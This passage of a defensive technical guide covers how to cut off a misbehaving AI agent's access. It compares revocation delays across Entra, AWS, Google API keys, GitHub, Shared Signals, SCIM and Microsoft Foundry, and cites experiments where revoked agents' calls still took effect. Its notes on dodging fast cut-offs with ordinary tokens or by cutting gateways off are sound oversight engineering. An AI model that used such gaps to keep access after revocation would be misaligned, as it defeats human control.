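Even at a service that supports CAE, the client has to request a CAE token each time, and ERNW observed Microsoft's own programs regularly requesting ordinary ones. For a vendor-hosted agent, the vendor's code determines which kind is requested. An attacker with a stolen refresh token can usually avoid the faster cut-off by requesting an ordinary access token. Customers can see which kind an agent uses in the "Is CAE Token" field of Entra's sign-in log. ERNW also summarises earlier tests by Fabian Bader in which ordinary tokens for Microsoft Graph sometimes stopped working early, for instance after an administrator disabled the account.

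CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours, much longer than ordinary ones, because Microsoft relies on events to end them. If neither an agent's misbehavior nor the change the team makes in response triggers an event, the agent could keep its access for more than a day. Only 7 of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such long tokens. Administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency, which determines how often users must sign in again.

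Access also takes time to return after a false alarm. Microsoft says that when an administrator re-enables an account shortly after disabling it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

### The faster cut-off for applications

The events above concern users, so they help with delegated access and with agents that have a user account. Continuous access evaluation (CAE) is more limited for workload identities, which software uses to sign in as itself. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph. It supports the service principals of line-of-business applications, which a company runs for its own purposes, but not managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles. The developer must also have written the application to request CAE tokens.

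Three events trigger the cut-off: an administrator disables the service principal, an administrator deletes it, or ID Protection detects a high risk. Within these limits, access to Graph can end in minutes instead of 60 to 90 minutes, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's August guidance. The summary describes the supported applications as single-tenant, meaning that each serves one company. A vendor usually registers one application for all its customers, so the feature probably doesn't cover an outside vendor's agent. Microsoft's page doesn't mention agent identities, so a company that wants to rely on CAE for them should disable a test agent and time how long its access to Graph lasts.

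Administrators can also trigger the cut-off by marking a service principal as compromised, using the command given in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). As with agent identities, the mark stops new tokens only if a Conditional Access policy blocks risky service principals, and creating such a policy requires a Workload Identities Premium licence, according to Microsoft. Disabling the service principal does not require such a policy.

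Deleting or disabling an application may not end its delegated access. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes an older experiment that deleted the service principal of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft testing tool, while a user's CAE token for it was still valid. The token kept working for up to 24 hours after Entra issued it, but blocking the user did end the access. Microsoft may have changed this since, but the result makes sense if Graph checks for events about the token's subject, the user. It is safer to disable the application and also revoke the sessions of everyone who used it.

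### Browser sessions

Some agents work through a web browser, filling in forms as a person would. After sign-in, the browser holds two session tokens, one from Entra and one from the web application. From then on, the application's own rules control access. Microsoft says that Entra can't directly revoke the application's session token, and that the application might never send the browser back to Entra while that token is valid.

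To end such a session, an administrator has to use the application's own controls, such as a button that signs a user out everywhere. Some applications also receive updates about disabled accounts from the company's directory and close those accounts' sessions in response. Entra typically sends these updates every 20 to 40 minutes, so they are a useful backup but slow in an emergency.

### Temporary cloud credentials

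On Amazon Web Services (AWS), an agent often gets its access through a role, a set of permissions that several people or programs can take on for a limited session. Session credentials last one hour by default, and the customer can extend this to 12 hours. Some other temporary AWS credentials can last 36 hours.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that nobody can revoke temporary credentials before they expire, but that AWS evaluates their permissions at every request. An administrator can therefore leave the credentials valid and remove everything they permit. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, when an administrator chooses "Revoke active sessions" for a role, AWS attaches a policy called AWSRevokeOlderSessions, which denies every action to credentials issued before a cut-off time.

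AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future. If the administrator presses the button at 9:20:00, credentials issued before about 9:20:30 stop working. The margin covers an agent that renews its session while the new policy is still spreading through AWS's systems. The administrator doesn't have to find the credentials or know how many copies exist, which helps considerably if an attacker has stolen some.

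The policy applies to everyone who uses the role, and people may lose unsaved work. It does not block sessions that begin after the cut-off. If the invoice agent can still take on the role at 9:21, it gets new credentials that work normally, so the administrator should remove its permission to use the role first. The policy also does not affect long-term access keys, which carry no issue time, so the administrator has to deactivate those separately.

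### API keys

Deleting an API key may not end access at once, even though a service looks up the key at each use. A large provider keeps copies of its records on many servers, and the deletion has to reach all of them.

Leon (2026) measured this delay for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, he created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. The last successful request came about 16 minutes after deletion in the median trial, nearly 8 in the shortest and nearly 23 in the longest. The success rate did not fall steadily, and one minute after deletion it was 79% in one trial and 5% in another.

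This makes agents harder to contain because a runtime may well retry failed calls. If 5% of requests get through, an agent that keeps trying will succeed about once in 20 attempts. Meanwhile, Google's console no longer shows the deleted key and groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN", so a responder can't easily tell which key is still in use.

How long a deleted credential keeps working depends heavily on its type. Leon found that Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute and its service account keys after about five seconds. Google closed his report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, and may have shortened the delay since. Until a team has tested the delay itself, Leon's advice to allow 30 minutes for a deletion and watch the key's traffic seems sensible.

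Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that AWS accepted access keys for about four seconds after deletion, long enough to create new credentials with them. After deleting a key, responders should check whether anyone used it to create another.

### GitHub's revocation by token type

Coding agents may reach a company's source code through several kinds of credential at once. Until recently, an administrator using GitHub's emergency controls on a user's credentials had to act on all of them together. In August 2026, GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* announced that administrators can choose a type: personal access tokens, SSH keys (which programs use to download and upload code), tokens for OAuth apps, or user tokens for GitHub Apps.

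If a compromised agent was connected to GitHub as an OAuth app, an administrator can revoke a user's OAuth app tokens without revoking their SSH keys, though this would also disconnect the user's other OAuth apps. Administrators can either deauthorize a credential, which withdraws its approval under the company's single sign-on, or revoke it, which cancels or deletes the credential itself. They can take either action for a whole enterprise or a single organisation within it, through the website or with a program. GitHub records each action in the audit log and emails the affected users.

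### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an agent's first harmful action until no service accepts its credentials. It has three parts:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + enforcement delay of the slowest service

Detection ends when someone sees a credible sign of trouble. Decision includes finding the right identity and getting approval to disable it, and ends when the team makes the change. If the team revokes everything at the same moment, the delays in the last part run in parallel, so that part lasts only as long as the slowest service takes.

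Suppose the team needs 20 minutes to detect the invoice agent's unwanted payments and another 10 to decide how to respond. The agent uses five services and holds a separate self-contained token for each. Every token lasts 60 minutes, and the agent's software renews it when it expires.

If the revocation comes at a moment unrelated to the renewals, a token with lifetime *L* is equally likely to have any remaining life between zero and *L*. The mean is *L*/2, or 30 minutes for a 60-minute token. With Entra's random lifetimes of 60 to 90 minutes, the mean remaining life is 38 minutes. This is slightly more than half the average lifetime of 75 minutes, because at any given moment an agent is more likely to be holding one of the longer tokens.

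The team has to wait for the longest of the five. The probability that one token has at most *t* minutes left is *t*/*L*. If the *n* tokens have independent renewal times, the probability that all of them have at most *t* minutes left is (*t*/*L*)ⁿ. The expected longest remaining life is then

∫₀ᴸ [1 − (*t*/*L*)ⁿ] d*t* = *nL*/(*n* + 1)

For five services and 60-minute tokens, this gives 5 × 60/6 = 50 minutes, so the expected exposure window is 20 + 10 + 50 = 80 minutes. The last term would be 30 minutes for one service and about 55 for ten, so each additional service adds less than the one before.

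The expected wait depends considerably on the assumption that the tokens are renewed independently. If the software fetched all five tokens when it started the task, they expire together and the expected wait is only 30 minutes. An attacker who controls the runtime might instead renew every token just before the revocation, which would make the wait the full 60 minutes. The full lifetime is therefore the safer figure for planning.

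It's often more useful to know how many calls the agent can make in this time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the worst case for a single credential as the call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes 10 calls a minute with a 60-minute token could therefore make up to 600 calls after the revocation.

The expected number of accepted calls is lower. If the invoice agent spreads its 10 calls a minute evenly over the five services, each service accepts 2 a minute for 30 minutes on average, which makes 300 calls. If the agent moves its calls to whichever service still accepts them, the expected number rises to 500 (10 calls a minute for 50 minutes). These calls are in addition to the 300 it made during detection and decision.

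The same rate shows how much the type of credential matters:

| Credential and service | Delay after the change | Calls at 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| CAE token, SharePoint or Teams | 40 seconds, the upper end of what ERNW usually measured | About 7 |
| CAE token, Exchange Online | 5 minutes, likewise | 50 |
| Deleted Google API key | 23 minutes, Leon's longest trial | Up to 230, since Google rejects some |
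| Ordinary Entra token | 90 minutes, the longest default under Conditional Access | 900 |
| CAE token when no event reaches the service | 28 hours | 16,800 |

With ordinary tokens, the enforcement delay is likely to be the largest part of the window, so the team would gain most by moving the agent to services with a faster cut-off or by shortening its tokens. Five-minute tokens would reduce the expected wait for five services from 50 minutes to about four. Entra lets administrators shorten some access tokens, but the setting doesn't apply to managed identities or CAE sessions. Once enforcement takes seconds, nearly all of the 300 or so calls in the example happen before anyone acts, so the team would gain little from further work on revocation compared with faster detection.

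A time limit only indirectly restricts an agent that can make many calls a minute. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests also limiting the number of uses. If a credential is limited to 50 calls, the agent can't make more with it even if the revocation arrives late, but one of those calls could still be a harmful payment. Someone has to keep a running count for each credential to enforce the limit, so a service could no longer rely on a self-contained token alone.

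## Getting every connected service to enforce a revocation

Microsoft can notify Exchange quickly about a disabled account because it runs both the directory and the mail service. The invoice agent's accounting system, ticketing tool and chat service may belong to three other companies, which won't know about the change unless someone tells them. Propagation means getting a revocation from the place where an administrator makes it to every service that must enforce it. Three methods can do this between companies. The Shared Signals Framework sends a notice, Global Token Revocation sends a command, and SCIM changes the account at the service. With any of them, a service can report success while the agent is still making payments.

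### Shared Signals and the session-revoked event

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for passing security news between companies' systems. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains several sign-in standards, announced the final version in September 2025. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, call the system that sends the news a transmitter, the system that gets it a receiver, and the standing arrangement between them a stream. If the manufacturer's identity provider is the transmitter and the accounting system is the receiver, a revocation goes as follows:

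1. Well before any incident, the accounting system asks the identity provider to open a stream and lists the types of event it wants. The identity provider replies with the types it will actually send.
2. An administrator revokes the agent's access. The identity provider writes a session-revoked event and signs it.
3. The identity provider pushes the event to an address at the accounting system, or holds it until the accounting system polls for it.
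4. The accounting system checks the signature, the issuer and the intended recipient, stores the event and acknowledges it.
5. The accounting system works out which of its sessions the event concerns and ends them.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the event as a short message that identifies the sender, the recipient and the subject, and may add the reason for the revocation and its time. The subject can be a single session, or a combination such as a user, a device and a customer company, and the event then covers every session that matches the combination. The profile applies to "human or robotic users", so an agent's account qualifies. But the event needn't list the agent's tokens, so the accounting system may have to work out which tokens belong to the subject.

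The standard doesn't guarantee step 5. Backman, Jones and colleagues, in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, tell receivers to reply with status code 202 as soon as they have checked and stored the event, and to do any further work afterwards. They add that events "are not commands" and that receivers may ignore the ones that don't interest them. The framework lets each deployment decide whether an event is information or an order. A 202 reply therefore proves only that the accounting system has stored a valid notice. If the receiver's software then fails to act, the identity provider has no reason to resend the event, and the receiver can't count on getting another copy.

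A stream can also fail before the transmitter sends an event. Some transmitters start each stream with no accounts and report only on those the receiver adds, so a newly created agent could be missing. A transmitter may pause, disable or delete a stream after a period without activity from the receiver, and accepting pushed events doesn't count as activity. The receiver has to call the stream's management interface, for instance to request a test event. Requesting one regularly keeps the stream open and shows that events arrive, but not that the service acts on them.

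A product can support the standard without supporting the session-revoked event. The draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, July 2026) requires a product to handle only one of three cases: ended sessions, changed credentials, or devices that stop meeting a company's rules. A customer should therefore ask a vendor specifically whether its product sends session-revoked events and whether it acts on them. Some identity products send them. For example, SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a transmitter that triggers session revocation when a person's or account's attributes change in certain ways. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page lists two free websites for testing transmitters and receivers.

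### Global Token Revocation

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a revocation request that needs only the user's identity, not the token. A security tool or identity provider sends the request to each service's authorization server. It can identify the user by email address, the service's own account number, or the identifier that the identity provider uses.

The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user authenticate again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but Parecki leaves this optional because a server may have no practical way to recall self-contained tokens. A success reply (status code 204) means the server has accepted the request and started the process, but a server may send it even if it will never invalidate the access tokens. A server that also supports Shared Signals can send the security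 tool a session-revoked event to confirm that the process is finished, but this is optional too.

According to Parecki, a receiver may or may not act on a Shared Signals event, whereas this request is a command with a defined list of outcomes. This helps during an incident because the responder at least knows what the service has agreed to do.

But the command targets users, which makes it awkward for agents. If the invoice agent works through the finance clerk's account, the command also ends the clerk's access to the service, and the agent can get new tokens when the clerk next signs in. If the agent has its own identity, the server may not apply the command to it. As with other token revocations, the team should first stop the agent from signing in again.

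An attacker who could send the command could log out a whole workforce, so Parecki recommends that each caller have a credential that permits only this request and only for that company's users. The preferred form is a signed token valid for about five minutes.

The proposal has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. Parecki submitted it as an individual draft, and it expired in August 2026, but Okta, where Parecki works, has built a product feature on it. According to Okta's *Universal Logout*, the feature ends a user's sessions and tokens when Okta's threat detection finds a change in risk or an administrator requests it. To use the feature with a generic application, the customer enters the application's revocation address, and the application must accept Okta's signed request, according to Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for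 supported apps*.

Other services support revocation through their own commands. Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* lists Salesforce, Slack (Enterprise version only), Zendesk and Zoom, and lists Microsoft 365 and several other Microsoft products as partially supported. Several of the commands have names like "Delete Session", but a person's browser session and an agent's OAuth tokens are often separate, so a customer should test whether the command stops both.

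*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes OpenID Provider Commands, a proposal that may eventually do a similar job. It lets an identity provider send a service a verifiable "Unauthorize" command to end an account's session.

### Deprovisioning through SCIM

Many companies already use SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard that lets a directory create, change and remove accounts at outside services. When an employee leaves, the directory sends each service a request to delete the account or mark it inactive. The manufacturer can do the same with an agent's account.

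A success reply shows that the service has accepted a change to the account. It doesn't show what happened to the tokens, because SCIM manages users and leaves tokens to the service. According to Babu's post on the blog of the security company SecureAuth, *Your agent does not log in. SCIM does not know that*, many vendors stop a deactivated user from signing in interactively but leave existing OAuth tokens valid until they expire. Others set a flag and wait for a nightly job to act on it, or cache the results of token checks for tens of minutes. Blocking interactive sign-in doesn't stop an agent that renews its access with a refresh token, because the agent never uses the sign-in page.

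SecureAuth sells an alternative, and Babu gives no measurements, so the post is more useful as a list of faults to test for than as evidence of how common they are. Babu does make a good point that the dashboard in a company's identity software may show a revocation as finished once all the requests have been sent, even if the slowest service hasn't enforced it yet. Services without a SCIM connection won't appear in the count.

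*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes experimental work on a SCIM record type for agents, with fields for their owners and group memberships. It recommends deleting this record everywhere when a company retires an agent or suspects a compromise, because revoking only the agent's tokens may leave a registration and trust relationships that someone could reuse. During an incident, though, the team should mark the account inactive and delete it later, as with any agent identity. Until services adopt the new record type, most will presumably treat an agent's account as an ordinary user account.

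| Method | What the service receives | What it must do | What a success reply proves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Signals | A signed notice that a session has ended | Check and store the notice; the deployment decides the rest | The service has stored a valid notice | Final standard |
| Global Token Revocation | A command that identifies a user | Revoke refresh tokens and require a new sign-in; access tokens are optional | Revocation has begun | Expired individual draft, in use at Okta |
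| SCIM | A request to delete or deactivate an account | Change the account; the vendor decides what happens to tokens | The service has accepted the change | Established standard; the extension for agents is experimental |

### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, examined what an observer can conclude from replies like these. They studied agents whose calls pass through several tool gateways, each of which remembers who has permission to do what, and divided a revocation into six stages:

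- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The transmitter puts a signed event in its queue.
- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the event.
- **C3:** The receiver has verified and stored the event.
- **C4:** Every gateway that might accept the agent's credential has stored the instruction to refuse it, and has returned a receipt.
- **C5:** No forbidden action has taken effect through any of those gateways during a set observation period.

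Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. A 202 reply from a receiver that follows the push standard is evidence of C2 and C3.

The paper also gives a short proof that nobody can infer from the first four stages alone that a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 even if every gateway gets the update and refuses the agent in the first, while one gateway misses the update and lets a payment through in the second. An observer who sees only those records has to give the same verdict on both. Calling them complete would be wrong about the second, and declining to do so would leave the first unconfirmed. To tell them apart, the observer needs evidence from the gateways and the systems behind them, or a guarantee about how gateways behave when they receive no updates.

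Receipts from every gateway don't prove that a revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that checks for completion and compared it with simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that accepted a stored event as completion was wrong in seven cases, and a rule that accepted receipts from every gateway was wrong in five. In those five, the observation period was still open, evidence about effects was missing, or a forbidden action had already gone through. The monitor made no mistakes, although its designers also wrote the cases. It covers only the gateways and calls on its list, so it can't rule out an unregistered gateway.

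### A fault between the receiver and its gateways

The main experiment ran on 16 machines in one Amazon cloud region. Eight were gateways, spread over three data-centre zones. The others included Keycloak, an open-source identity provider whose Shared Signals transmitter is still experimental, and two receivers. Receiver A passed revocations on to four gateways, and receiver B to the other four. The gateways sat in front of a file service and a database.

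The test used 225 calls, based on tool calls that agents had made in an earlier benchmark. Liu and colleagues replaced each original action with a harmless one they could count, either writing a file or adding a database row. They assigned the calls to gateways in rotation, so receiver A's gateways got 113 calls and receiver B's got 112.

Each round had three phases. In the normal phase, Keycloak logged out a session and pushed the event to both receivers, which informed their gateways before the 225 calls arrived. In the faulty phase, a firewall rule on receiver B's machine blocked the receiver from informing its gateways, but Keycloak could still reach receiver B and the calls could still reach the gateways. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule and tried again. They alternated the order of the normal and faulty phases, and counted files and rows instead of relying on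 the gateways' replies.

They ran 30 rounds, then another 30 on a second group of 16 machines. In all 60 faulty phases, receiver B acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways still accepted all 112 of their calls. All of them took effect, half as files and half as database rows. Receiver A's gateways refused all of their calls. No call took effect under normal delivery or after recovery.

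The share of calls that got through, 112 of 225 (49.78%), depends on how many gateways receiver B served. It served four of the eight, and those four had 112 calls. If it had served two, the share would have been about a quarter. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often such faults occur. Repeating the experiment 60 times with the same result shows only that the outcome is reproducible once the connection fails.

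Liu and colleagues wrote the receivers and gateways themselves, so the experiment doesn't expose a defect in any product. It does show how little the sender can see. A vendor that accepts the manufacturer's revocation at one address and enforces it on many internal servers has the same kind of internal connection as receiver B, and the manufacturer sees only the reply from that address. When Liu and colleagues used an independently maintained policy engine to make the decisions and a different tool to cause the fault, 112 of 225 calls again took effect, so the effect wasn't specific to their gateways.

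Adding polling as a second delivery route would not necessarily have helped. In another test, receiver B had to poll Keycloak for its events. Its gateway accepted calls until the poll and refused all 225 calls afterwards, so polling can deliver a revocation. But in the faulty runs, Keycloak had already recorded the pushed event as delivered and no longer held it for collection. An automatic repair therefore has to start when a gateway's receipt is missing, because a repair that waits for a missing acknowledgement from the receiver will never start.

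### The same fault with a live agent

An agent may give up or try another tool after a refusal, which replayed calls can't do. So Liu and colleagues also tested the agent that comes with MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks involving files and databases. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. It attempted each of ten tasks twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, normal delivery, and the fault.

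The revocation came just after the agent's first tool call finished, before the agent saw the result. Under normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways refused all of them, and nothing changed. Under the fault, the agent made 344 further calls across 18 runs. All of them reached the tools, and 145 made changes, 66 in the file system and 79 in the database.

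The difference between 31 and 344 suggests that this agent mostly stopped after a refusal and carried on when its calls succeeded. 145 out of 344 isn't a general rate of harm, because the number of calls depended on what the agent did next, and many calls only read data. In two of the faulty runs with further calls, nothing changed.

The agent also met the benchmark's success criteria in only 4 of the 60 attempts. Current models are far more capable, and a better agent would probably accomplish more with its calls. It might also keep looking for another way in after a refusal, so the small number of attempts under normal delivery may not hold for a more capable agent.

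A customer that can't inspect a vendor's gateways can most easily find evidence of enforcement in the connected service's own logs. If the accounting system's log shows refused requests from the agent and no accepted ones for some time after the revocation, enforcement is working there. A log with no requests at all is weaker evidence, since the agent may have had nothing to do.

### Tokens that agents narrow and pass on offline

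In the cases so far, the issuer knows which credentials exist, but it doesn't with some tokens designed for agents that delegate parts of a task to other agents. For example, the invoice agent might have a token to read and pay invoices, and want a helper agent to only read them. With token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, it can make a more restricted token for the helper without contacting the issuer.

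Macaroons do this with a keyed hash, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. If the issuer's secret is *K*, the first two codes are

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only")

The issuer gives the invoice agent the identifier and *s*₀. The agent adds the restriction "read only", computes *s*₁ and passes the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁ to the helper. The helper can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove the first one because it doesn't have *s*₀. A service that knows *K* recomputes the chain and checks that the last code matches. Biscuits do much the same with public-key signatures.

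Agents can quickly create new tokens and pass them to other agents without a central server, but the issuer then has no record of those tokens or of who holds them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because when a user withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear, immediate way to extend the withdrawal to tokens already passed down the chain.

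Every descendant of a Macaroon still includes the original identifier, so a service could reject the whole family by blocking that identifier. But the revocation must still reach the service first, and blocking the family stops every helper, whether or not it did anything wrong. The main alternative is OAuth Token Exchange, in which the agent requests each narrower token from an authorization server. The server then has a record of every token and can refuse to issue more, but each handover requires an extra request.

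*Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes capping the number of times a token can be used. The cap is most valuable where nobody can guarantee that a token will be revoked in time, but offline tokens make uses harder to count. Suppose the invoice agent's token allows 50 calls and the agent passes it to ten helpers. If the service counts each helper's token separately, the helpers can make 500 calls in total, so the service has to count all their calls against the original identifier.

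If eight gateways each keep their own count, a cap of 50 calls allows up to 400. The gateways can share one counter, but then they have to consult it at every call and can't work offline. Or the issuer can divide the allowance in advance and let each gateway accept about six calls. The gateways then don't need to communicate, but an agent that does most of its work through one gateway will run out before it has made 50 calls.

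### Refusing calls when the status is unknown

A gateway that can't check whether a credential is still valid has to either accept the call (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Failing closed would have prevented every forbidden effect in Liu and colleagues' faulty runs, provided that the gateways had detected the fault. With pushed events, they might not have detected it. Most of the time there are no revocations to report, so a gateway can't tell a broken connection from a period without revocations unless it is supposed to receive messages at regular intervals.

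When a fault is accidental, refusing calls also blocks legitimate ones. Liu and colleagues compared ten methods in a simulation with 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which were cut off from revocation updates. Checking the status at every call, and refusing if the check failed, blocked 20% of legitimate calls and needed 600 messages per gateway. Pushing each revocation directly, with a separate repair route through other gateways and a readable log, blocked no legitimate calls, let through an average of 0.9 revoked calls per gateway and needed about 8 messages. Polling a log every ten seconds needed only 6 messages but let through about 50 revoked calls.

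The repair route's advantage shrank in a harsher test that cut off half the gateways. The route still let through fewer than two revoked calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages, more than the researchers' preset limit of 8.1. All ten methods were simplified models, not real products, so the comparison is a better guide to the general trade-off than to the exact numbers.

Liu and colleagues don't recommend one policy for all cases, and a rough calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the credential has been revoked when its status is unknown, *H* the harm from accepting a revoked call, and *D* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better when

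*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/(*H* + *D*)

Suppose a delay costs the manufacturer $1. For a payment that could lose $10,000, refusing is better if there is more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the credential has been revoked. For a search that could do $5 of harm, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 6. On an ordinary day, almost every unknown status comes from a network fault and the chance of revocation is tiny, so refusing searches would mostly interrupt useful work. The calculation changes if an attacker can cause the fault. By cutting a gateway off, the attacker could keep a stolen credential working if the policy is to accept requests when the status is unknown, or stop all the company's agents if the policy is to refuse them.

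A compromise is to let a gateway rely on its last successful check for a limited time. If the limit is five minutes, an agent that makes 10 calls a minute can make at most 50 through a gateway that has lost contact, and outages shorter than five minutes interrupt nobody. The gateway needs a regular signal, but this takes fewer messages than a check at every call. In the simulation, the heartbeat method used 12 messages per gateway, compared with 600. Payments and deletions could still require a fresh check each time. The manufacturer can set these rules on gateways it runs itself, but for a vendor's service it has to ask what the vendor chose.

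## Vendor-hosted and no-code agents

Most platforms that host agents give the customer's administrators at least one way to switch an agent off, but the labels on these controls don't reliably indicate what they do. For example, choosing "Block" for a misbehaving invoice agent may stop employees from opening it but not stop it from paying invoices.

### Block, Stop and Delete in Microsoft Foundry

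Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, is a service for building agents and running them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Suppose the manufacturer has built its invoice agent there. Employees talk to the agent in Teams, and the ordering system calls it directly whenever an invoice arrives.

Microsoft lets administrators block, stop or delete an agent. "Block", in the Microsoft 365 admin center, hides the agent from employees in Teams and Copilot, but the agent keeps working everywhere else, so other software can still call it. "Stop" takes away the computing resources the agent runs on, so neither employees nor other software can use it until an administrator starts it again. "Delete" permanently removes the agent's resources from Azure. Microsoft tells administrators to prefer Stop.

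Where Block works depends on the tool used to build the agent. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool, it works in Copilot and other programs such as Outlook and Teams. For agents built in Foundry, it works only in Copilot Chat, according to a different Microsoft page that doesn't mention Teams. An administrator who relies on Block should therefore try to open the agent in each program afterwards.

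Foundry's own management console has a different "Block" button, for agents that a company runs on other infrastructure and has registered in Foundry. Microsoft has no access to those machines and can't stop the agent, so the button makes Foundry refuse requests that clients send to the agent. The agent keeps running, and if it runs on a schedule or has already begun a task, it can presumably go on using its credentials.

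Stop prevents new runs but does not terminate existing ones, and it may take a few minutes. An agent partway through a batch of 200 invoices could therefore pay the rest. If the accounting system relies on Entra, the administrator should also disable the agent's Entra identity so that the batch fails when the current token expires.

### Agents that administrators cannot stop

Some Foundry agents have no Stop button, depending on their type and on whether a developer has published them. Publishing gives an agent its own address and resources.

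| Agent | What the administrator can do |
|---|---|
| Published agent | Stop and restart it |
| Unpublished agent made from a prompt or a workflow | Only delete it, because it has no resources of its own to stop |
| Unpublished hosted agent, which runs the developer's code in a container | Delete it; Microsoft's pages disagree about stopping it |
| Agent in Azure Logic Apps, a tool for automating workflows | Stop it, together with every other workflow in the same Logic Apps resource |
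| Agent on outside infrastructure | Block incoming requests to it |

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers can manually stop hosted agents, which matters in an incident. The page on the management console lists Stop as available for them, and a command reference lists a stop command as a preview feature. But according to *Manage hosted agents*, there are no manual start or stop operations, because Foundry supplies computing resources when a request arrives and withdraws them after 15 idle minutes.

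Deleting a hosted agent ends its active sessions but also destroys the agent and all its versions. Administrators may therefore have to choose between a reversible action that lets the current run continue and an irreversible one that ends it. Disabling the agent's identity is often a better first step than either, because it limits what the run can reach and preserves the agent's code and settings for the investigation.

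To do this, the administrator needs to know which identity the agent is using, and a Foundry agent may have several. Developers build agents inside a project, which has a shared identity, and each agent also gets its own. But when a prompt agent receives requests at an address that serves the whole project, it runs under the project's identity. When a developer publishes an agent, Foundry creates an "agent application" with another identity.

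Suppose the invoice agent's developer tested it at the project's address and later published it. Payments from the published version would appear under the application's identity, while payments from forgotten test software that still uses the project's address would appear under the project's identity. Disabling the application's identity would stop only the published version's payments. Disabling the project's identity would stop the test software's payments but could also interrupt every other agent that relies on that identity. Microsoft advises against using project addresses in production. Foundry doesn't add them to the company's central list of agents, so the responder may have to ask the developer whether any software still uses one.

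The central list can also show the agent and its application as two separate agents. Administrators can tell them apart by the resource ID, which contains "/agents/" for the agent and "/applications/" for the application. The Microsoft 365 admin center offers Stop only for applications.

### Permission to press Stop

An administrator's role in Entra doesn't carry over to Azure, which has its own permissions. Someone who can see the agent in the admin center, and can disable its identity, may have no right to stop it. A Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, can get around this as follows:

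1. The administrator turns on elevated access, which gives the power to assign roles in all the company's Azure subscriptions.
2. With that power, the administrator takes the Foundry Owner role for the one agent application.
3. The administrator stops the agent.
4. Afterwards, the administrator gives up the Foundry Owner role and then the elevated access.

The admin center can guide a Global Administrator through the first two steps. An AI Administrator, the role a company might well give to the person in charge of its agents, can't turn on elevated access and has to find the agent's owner or a Global Administrator. At night, this could take longer than the rest of the response. A company can prepare by making the right people eligible for the required role in advance. They then activate it only when needed, for a limited time, and Azure records the activation.

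If there is an active security threat, Microsoft advises administrators to stop the agent first and tell its owners later. If the agent is misbehaving without endangering security, administrators should normally speak to the owners before stopping it, because the owners know what depends on it. They should normally do the same before restarting it. According to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), a sponsor can disable an agent's identity in Entra, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it. The finance manager who sponsors the invoice agent can therefore disable it quickly but should know who can re-enable it after a false alarm.

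Stopping an agent can also affect other companies, because Stop and Delete affect every tenant that the agent application serves. A tenant is a customer's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. If the manufacturer shares its invoice agent with two subsidiaries that have their own tenants, stopping the agent would interrupt their work too.

If a software vendor instead built the agent in the vendor's own Azure subscription, the manufacturer has no rights over the agent's resources and can't stop it. The manufacturer can block its employees from using the agent and disable the agent's identity in its own directory. For anything more, it has to ask the vendor, which may hesitate to interrupt service for fifty customers because one has a problem.

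### Agents that run on their maker's connections

An agent on a no-code platform may use the credentials of the person who built it, whom Copilot Studio calls the maker. When makers add a tool, such as a connection to a ticketing system, they can either require each user to sign in to it or supply the maker's own credentials for everyone.

In an everyday example from a Microsoft forum, Duffy (2026) had read-only access to ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, and wanted colleagues to get information from it through an agent. The solution was a setting called "maker-provided credentials". The setting is understandably popular, since nobody else has to request access or sign in, but Microsoft warns that users can then see data, or carry out actions, that only the maker's account permits.

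Connecting an agent with its maker's credentials makes the agent harder to contain. The connected service attributes every request to the maker, no matter who typed it, and disabling the agent's own identity in Entra may not affect the connection.

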